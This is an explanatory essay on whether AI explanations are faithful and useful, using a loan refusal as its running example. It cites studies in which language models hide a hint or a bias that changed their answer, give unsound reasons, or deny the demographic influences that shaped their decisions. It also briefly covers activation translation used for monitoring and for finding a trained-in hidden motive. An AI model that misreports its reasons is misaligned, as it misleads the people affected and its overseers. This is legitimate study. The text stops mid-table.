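*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's attribution can be worthless for inferring how a change in that feature would affect the score. An applicant who reads that income counted +0.10 will naturally conclude that a higher income would help, but it might not. The paper's main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

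A model whose only feature is income shows the core of the argument. Suppose the baseline person earns £10,000 and scores 0.50, and the applicant earns £30,000 and scores 0.60. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference in scores, +0.10. The score might rise steadily with income, or it might peak at 0.70 at £20,000 and fall as income increases further. The attribution is +0.10 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a pay rise would raise or lower her score.

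The theorem generalises this. If someone tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart using only the attribution, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls, any rule she uses has a guaranteed rate of recognising each kind. Those two rates cannot add up to more than one, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

The theorem requires the feature to vary over a range around the applicant's value and the baseline to include values further away. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the applicant with simple bends elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The lender's model has two yes-or-no inputs, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the first row of the table shows a related failure in which debt gets zero even though changing it would reverse the decision.

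This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. On data in tables, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because both questions are about nearby inputs. On images, all the methods were close to chance. The datasets and networks were small, so the results don't show how often SHAP would mislead a real lender.

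The theorem shows that Shapley values do not, in general, indicate what would happen if a feature changed. It does not show that they are miscalculated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreports the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Post hoc explanations can still be reliable in some cases. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient reliably shows the effect of a very small change to the input. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and examine the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. This takes computing time, but a company that owns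 the model can usually do it.

### Attempted repairs

*VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a more local variant of SHAP, intended to make attributions less dependent on distant inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. Group scores suit the lender's model, in which 0.20 of the score depends on having both adequate income and low debt. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

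Caraker and colleagues address a different problem, which arises when features are correlated. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another a model that relies mainly on the ratio. The researchers prove that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, remain stable when developers retrain, and order every feature. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes reversals rare but reports some features as tied.

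The averaging is useful to someone who wants to know what matters in lending data generally, and the theorem is about importance across all cases. Averaging is less suitable for a letter explaining one refusal. If retraining produced a model that relied on different facts, a faithful explanation should change too. An average over 25 models, most of which had no part in the decision, would be stable partly because it no longer described the model used to refuse her.

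The numbers in an explanation can depend on the form of the data, even when the model is fixed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations with one feature given as an exact figure and then sorted into bands. In up to 94% of cases, the SHAP values changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. But the rankings of the features barely changed. The test covered only one dataset and one feature, but it gives some reason to trust a statement that debt mattered most more than one that debt accounted for 43% of the decision.

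Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for disclosing them in studies. These disclosures would let an auditor repeat the calculation, but the applicant would probably find it more useful to be told in one sentence whom the lender compared her with.

### What the tools are good for

Defenders of these methods can point to their record in finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers could confirm the problem without LIME by counting words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.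 The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this dataset and would have failed on messages from other sources.

The explanation could be useful here without being exactly right, because it only had to suggest a fault specific enough to check, namely that the classifier depended on words it should ignore. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as one signal among several in testing a model.

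SHAP computes its values from the model's own outputs by a fixed formula, so Leonelli (2026) goes too far in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* by arguing that LIME and SHAP explanations have "no formal relationship to the model they purport to explain". But the criticism has a sound basis, because SHAP values describe how the output depends on the inputs, not the steps the system takes to produce it. If the lender stored its four scores in a table and looked them up, SHAP would give exactly the same values as for the formula or the neural network. An applicant may need to know only how the output depends on the inputs. NIST's definition of explanation accuracy allows either kind of explanation, as it refers to the reason for the output "and/or" the process.

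These tools help developers debug models, but they are harder to rely on in refusal letters. A developer who suspects a fault can run more tests, but an applicant has only one letter and no access to the model. The developer also wants to find the fault, while a lender may prefer that it stay hidden, and the owner of a model can deliberately make its explanations misleading. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post hoc tools cannot certify that a model treats people fairly.

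If the applicant's question is precise, the lender may not need an attribution method. For example, if she asks what her score would have been with low debt, the lender can change that entry, run the model again and read off 0.90. This is a counterfactual explanation. It is faithful however opaque the network is, because it comes from running the model, but someone still has to decide which change to try.

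## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

The lender could also give each application file to a language model and have it write both the decision and the letter. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) notes that organisations increasingly use such models to screen job applicants and grade written work, and often supervise them by asking for reasons. The refused applicant could ask why her debt mattered, ask again in simpler words, and get a fluent reply each time. In 2021, NIST knew of no system that could do this.

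Language models can easily meet NIST's first two principles because they write fluently. They can give reasons for almost any decision and rephrase them until the applicant understands. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with the decision, so fluency doesn't settle whether an explanation meets the third principle, faithfulness. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces the reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a letter that gives high debt as the reason for a rejection is plausible even if debt didn't affect the model's decision.

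Sometimes a plausible explanation is what the reader needs. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?". In its example, a system recommends changing a patient's medication, and clinical reasons help the practitioner more than a list of SHAP values does. This seems right for recommendations, since the practitioner can check the clinical reasons against the patient. But the applicant cannot check whether her letter gives the actual reasons the lender refused her.

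### Reasoning, justification and internal activity

An "explanation" of a language model's decision can mean three things. The first is a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because a model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. The second is a *justification*, which the model writes after the answer when a user asks for reasons, so it cannot have affected that answer. The third is a researcher's description of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

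A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match how it computed that answer, even for simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal components worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying, which explains addition well but leaves out the lookup.

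People also report their own reasons unreliably. Barez and colleagues still think it's fair to expect more of a model, partly because researchers may inspect its activations, whereas nobody may freely inspect a person's thoughts.

### Testing stated reasons with a hint

The usual test of faithfulness resembles the counterfactual check the lender can run on any model. Researchers add a cue that should be irrelevant, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue. Suppose somebody adds a note to the applicant's file saying the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approves her without the note but refuses her with it, and its letter mentions only her debt, the letter has left out something that changed the decision.

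Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers. In another of the team's tests, described in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotyped trait.

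*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes a similar test on newer models that write long chains of thought. The prompt included a hint that suggested an answer. The models usually adopted that answer, though they would often have answered differently without the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training a model to reason at length may help somewhat, since another study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, only 7%.

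The two figures for DeepSeek-R1, 39% and 59%, suggest how much the result depends on the test. It also depends on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same outputs with two automatic methods and got faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, although the models' ranking stayed much the same. These studies establish that models often omit a hint that changed their answer, but the results vary too much to give a single rate.

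The letter may also be less faithful than the reasoning that preceded it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the answer shown to the user in 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer did not. A lender that kept the chain of thought could sometimes find the real reason there when the letter sent to the applicant left it out.

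### Medical, hiring and loan decisions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases but followed it about as often as the others did. The position trick from 2023 had almost no effect on these models, so at least one older weakness may have faded.

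The same researchers also had each model quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, though not proof. It is weaker evidence than the hint test, because a patient may have several symptoms that point to the same disease, and a doctor who didn't know about one of them would also keep her diagnosis. Even so, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in evaluating clinical reasoning and says this study comes closest to a partial solution.

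A planted hint is artificial, and a lender would want to know whether ordinary facts in a file have the same effect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* on seven models from 2025, using decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. One language model read a sample of the files and proposed facts that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. The researchers then generated two versions of each file that differed in one such fact, and had the tested model decide on both. They reported a fact as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

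In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants of a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants of a majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Either explanation would seem reasonable in a decision letter, and either applicant would conclude that debt had been the issue. Five of the seven models favoured women for loans, and three favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, but the models usually didn't cite those facts either.

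The loan files were synthetic, and an edit meant to change one fact may have changed others too. Decisions flipped in both directions, and the finding is that they flipped more often in one direction than the other, which doesn't show that religion settled any particular case. An applicant couldn't detect the influence from a single letter, though an auditor with 2,500 files could.

Mentioning a fact does not guarantee faithfulness either. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to applicants' demographics far more than the other models did, but in loan decisions its reasoning dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a model could pass this part of the test by denying a real influence.

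### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is unfair because it treats incomplete explanations as if they were unsound. *A Removal Based Approach* distinguishes an *incomplete* explanation, which omits factors that influenced the answer, from an *unsound* one, which cites factors that did not. The lender's false letter about low income was unsound. A letter that gives the applicant's debt as the reason and omits the manager's note may be only incomplete, if her debt also counted. A language model makes a huge number of calculations in parallel, so any readable account of them has to leave most of them out.

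They first reproduced the usual result on three small models answering multi-step general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. They then replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so at least some of the text had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

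They also sampled many responses to each question to find how likely it was that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the figure for one model rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would reach about 89% in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and an applicant gets only one letter. Extra attempts made little difference when the researchers put the hint in the prompt's formatting code or marked the suggested option with black squares.

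Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove the rest of its reasoning false. Barez and colleagues ask only for the causes that were critical to the answer, not a complete record. So if the letter left out the role of the applicant's religion, it would harm her far more than if it left out how the model weighed her debt against her income.

The best evidence that a model's stated reasoning is informative comes from hard problems with several steps, where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. In a long calculation, for example, the model may use a number it wrote down earlier. Even in these problems, the text can mislead. Barez and colleagues cite models that wrote down a wrong intermediate result, such as 16 for the long side of a triangle, and then used the correct 13 without comment. They also cite experiments in which meaningless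 filler, such as a row of dots, improved a model's performance. A chain of thought may therefore help partly by letting the model do more computation, whatever the words mean.

Deciding on a loan from a short file is different, because a model can probably do it without writing anything down first. The range of such tasks seems to be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

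### Reading the model's activations

If what a model writes is an unreliable guide to its decisions, researchers can try to explain them from its activations. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. In the team's December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that a full account has proved difficult and that the team has moved to work with nearer-term uses. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Explaining a decision to an applicant would still require someone to work out how those neurons processed her file.

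Translating activations into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a set of activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. The score for the pair is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the activations)

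A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. To score well, a text must carry information about the activations, but the formula doesn't require its individual statements to be true.

Some of the texts contain false statements. For a couplet about a carrot, the text correctly gave "rabbit" as the next rhyme Claude Opus 4.6 had ready, but it also included a quotation about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. To check the claim about the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted the result back into activations and fed the difference into the model. The model then usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though such interventions worked only about half the time.

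The translations have helped find a real fault. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the translations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. In another test, they had an automated investigator look for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and under 3% without them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

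Anthropic advises reading these texts for recurring themes and confirming those themes by other methods, because a false claim about a model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch than an invented detail such as a jacket. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of word fragments for every set of activations it translates. Lindsey considers such translation tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but he does not think it is reliable enough yet to be a main safeguard.

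A lender could still use a translation to decide what to test. If the translation mentioned the applicant's religion, the lender could delete that fact from her file, run the model again and compare the decisions. It would have to run the model several times on each version of the file, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

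## Do people judge better when they are given explanations?

Phillips and colleagues begin NIST's report with a story about one author's father, who trusted his cancer treatment because his oncologist explained it in a way he could understand. The explanation meant a lot to him, but it might have led him to trust the wrong treatment just as much.

Suppose a clerk reviews each of the neural network's recommendations before the lender sends a letter. She sees the score and an explanation, and she can overrule the network. The explanation might make her more satisfied with the system and more willing to trust it. It might help her predict what the network will recommend for the next file. It might help her rely on the network appropriately, accepting its recommendations when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. Or it might improve the lender's decisions, so that the lender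 approves more applicants who would repay and fewer who would not.

An explanation can achieve some of these four outcomes without the others, though people often treat them as one. A clerk who can perfectly predict the network's recommendations knows that it will recommend refusing anyone whose recorded debt is high, but she still can't tell whether the record is out of date. NIST's definition of "meaningful" requires only that she understand the explanation, and Phillips and colleagues describe measuring understanding as an area of ongoing work.

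### Empty reasons

In a well-known 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, an experimenter asked people about to use a university photocopier whether she could go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when she gave no reason and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", an empty reason because it applies to everyone using a photocopier. When the favour was larger, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while saying she was in a rush raised agreement to 42%. Empty reasons may therefore persuade people mainly when little is at stake.

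Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Participants used a program that recommended food with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but the study had only 30 participants and could easily have missed a difference.

A much larger experiment suggests that an explanation's content does matter when the decision is serious. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of three imagined public decisions, about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a university place. Some participants read only the outcome. Others also read that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", and others read the general criteria instead. The remaining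 groups read the criteria plus either the specific cause of the outcome or a change that would have reversed it.

Reasons specific to the case made decisions seem fairer than abstract, formal reasons did. They raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap between the two. But the participants could not check the reasons they read. The lender's false letter about low income is also specific to the applicant, and she would probably find it fairer than a letter that cited the regulations.

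### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone saw the same flats and, for all but one of them, the same predictions, so differences in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

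In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary flats. Following it more closely would have made their estimates somewhat more accurate, because the model's predictions were better than the participants' final estimates.

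The most worrying result was that seeing the model's formula made people worse at pricing unusual flats. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, even when a flat had the odd combination of more bathrooms than bedrooms, so it priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants with no model gave better estimates than those with one, and those who saw the formula did worse than those who saw the model as a black box.

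An unfaithful explanation can't have caused this, because the formula was the model. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. That comparison is weaker evidence, since other parts of the procedure also changed.

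The participants were members of the public who were paid a fixed fee to price flats, and only two of the flats tested whether they noticed mistakes. A trained loan clerk might do better. Even so, a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole US gave much the same results. A lender cannot assume that printing the formula next to each score will help its clerk notice an odd file.

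### Explanations of wrong advice

Before 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time when working alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and so would have looked like a good explanation.

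Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that LIME identified as counting most or phrases that a person had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

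On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer got 88%, which is not a significant difference. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

This lack of an overall effect concealed two effects that roughly cancelled out. Explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A calculation with invented acceptance rates shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender's network gives the right recommendation 84% of the time, and the clerk can only accept it or choose the opposite. Her accuracy is then

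0.84 × (share of right recommendations she accepts) + 0.16 × (share of wrong recommendations she rejects)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 95% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 45% | 55% |
| Accuracy of her decisions | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Wrong recommendations followed, per 1,000 files | 72 | 88 |

The clerk's accuracy hardly changes, but she now follows 16 more wrong recommendations in every 1,000 files. Right recommendations are so much more common that accepting one more percentage point of them makes up for accepting five more points of the wrong ones. A lender that measured only accuracy would miss that the explanations have made her worse at catching the network's mistakes, which is what it employs her to do.

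The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried giving people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer is not enough if people can't work out a better one. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw a version of this design with human-written explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, though the first group was not significantly more accurate.

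Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

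The researchers also tested models that they had deliberately biased, for example to rely on the patient's age. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians evidently did not use this evidence of a fault.

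### When explanations help

The newest large review is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Their 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI, gave similar figures of 0.64 and −0.23.

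In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is the best recent evidence that explanations improve decisions, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the systems that gave explanations may have differed in other ways. The analysis also measured gains against people working alone, and people gained most where the AI was better than they were. Explanations could therefore increase the gain just by making people agree with a good system more often, as in the hotel review study.

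*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to measure how much useful information explanations added to what people already had. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, which they are bad at doing alone. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that readers would have missed. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. The lender's clerk has already seen that the applicant's recorded debt is high, so highlighting that entry would add almost nothing, but the date of the entry might show her that it needs checking.

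Whether an explanation helps also depends on how easily a person can check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made a mistake easy to spot. People had little reason to check an explanation when doing so took about as much effort as solving the maze. A route through a maze is easy to check because a wrong one runs into a wall. The loan clerk can compare the debt entry with a recent bank statement, but she has no quick way to check whether the network gives debt the right weight.

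Asking people to think before they see the advice can also help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people stop and think, for instance by having them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. In a task about choosing healthier ingredients for meals, the 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. A company that chose designs by user preference might well reject the most effective ones.

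Practice may help if people find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies, covering 14 tasks, that gave participants feedback on their performance. Such learning is difficult in lending because the clerk can eventually find out whether an applicant she approved repaid the loan, but nobody finds out whether an applicant she refused would have.

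### Trust in unfavourable decisions

Unlike the clerk, the applicant does not make the decision, but she has to choose whether to accept it. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that explanations make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case.

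On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to people's sense that the court had treated them with respect.

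The general explanation therefore had 86% of the specific one's effect on appeals (a fall of 0.80 compared with 0.93). But a description of how a system works is the same for everyone, whether the court decided their case rightly or wrongly. Although it might give them good reason to think the system is reliable overall, it could not help them tell whether their own ruling was wrong.

Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which appeals people drop. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, of which 20 are wrong, and half of the people affected appeal. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, appeals against correct rulings fall from 40 to 32, and eight people avoid the expense and worry of a case they should lose. But appeals against wrong rulings fall from 10 to 8, so two people give up a chance to have a mistake reversed. An explanation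 that helped people judge their rulings would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. The reported averages do not separate the two kinds of appeal.

Even a hopeless appeal may have some value to the person who makes it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that contesting a ruling both corrects errors and respects the dignity of the people involved. The Dublin researchers found that an explanation can also show respect. Some people may want nothing more, but an explanation is a poor substitute for an appeal when it persuades someone not to challenge a wrong ruling.

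In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrows if the AI's decisions are easier to interpret or if it gives people a hearing. The preference for human judges seemed to come mainly from beliefs that they reach more accurate outcomes and consider cases more thoroughly. An explanation may change those beliefs without making the court any more accurate or thorough.

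All these participants judged imagined cases, where saying they would appeal took no effort. People who have lost a real case may read an explanation more critically, or may be too discouraged to appeal whatever it contains. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how people have evaluated AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. A court or lender could learn more by sending explanations to only some people, then having an independent reviewer check a sample of unappealed decisions from both groups. If the explanations helped people judge, the reviewer would find fewer mistakes among the unappealed decisions in the group that received them.

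## Can a system tell when it should not decide?

A clerk is more likely to notice an odd file if the system declines to score it and passes it to her. Phillips and colleagues describe two situations in which a system should decline under NIST's fourth principle, knowledge limits. The input may be outside the system's domain, like the apple shown to the bird classifier, or it may be of the right kind but leave the system with too little confidence in its best answer. In their example of the second, the classifier reports that it has found a bird but the picture is too poor to identify it. That reply is useful because the user can take a better photograph. A lender whose system declined to score an application could similarly ask the applicant for a recent bank statement.

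The 2020 version of the principle mentioned only the conditions that engineers had designed and tested a system for. Phillips and Przybocki gave the example of a system built to compare faces seen from the front, which should alert its operators instead of comparing two faces seen from the side. For voice recognition, they suggested a "no-decision" range of scores for recordings that are too short or full of laughter. The 2021 report added sufficient confidence to the principle. It found too little work on measuring knowledge limits to include them in its review of evaluation methods, although the theory of when a system should decline to decide is much older.

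### What a confidence score has to mean

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the scores it applies to. A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match what happens. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. If 120 of 200 people who scored 0.60 repaid, the lender's model is calibrated at that score. But if only 150 of 200 people who scored 0.90 repaid, a rate of 75%, the model is overconfident at that score, and the lender has been approving people whose real chance of repaying is below its threshold of 0.80.

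A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell people apart. If the lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common and its scores are right, 65% of all applicants would repay. A model that gave every applicant a score of 0.65 would then be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the lender choose among them.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow worked out when a system should decline. Let a wrong decision cost 1, a right one cost nothing, and abstaining cost c, which covers the delay and the reviewer's time. If the system's confidence in its best answer is p, then

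expected cost of deciding = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

expected cost of abstaining = c

The system should decide only when p is at least 1 − c, because the expected loss from deciding, 1 − p, is then no greater than c, the loss from not deciding. If c = 0.20, the system needs at least 80% confidence.

Approving the refused applicant, who scored 0.60, would be wrong 40% of the time, and refusing her would be wrong 60% of the time. Both exceed 0.20, so the rule refers her to a human. The lender would approve anyone at 0.80 or above, refuse anyone at 0.20 or below, and refer everyone in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figures and points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This partly answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal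 and Unknown* (2018) that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The model still has to place each person on the correct side of each cut-off.

The derivation also assumes that wrongly refusing someone costs as much as wrongly approving someone. But the lender acts as if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, since it approves only at 0.80 or more, the point where those costs make the two expected losses equal (0.20 × 1 = 0.80 × 0.25). Including those costs in the calculation changes the choice for the applicant.

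| Action at a score of 0.60 | Expected cost if errors cost the same | Expected cost by the lender's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.40 | 0.40 |
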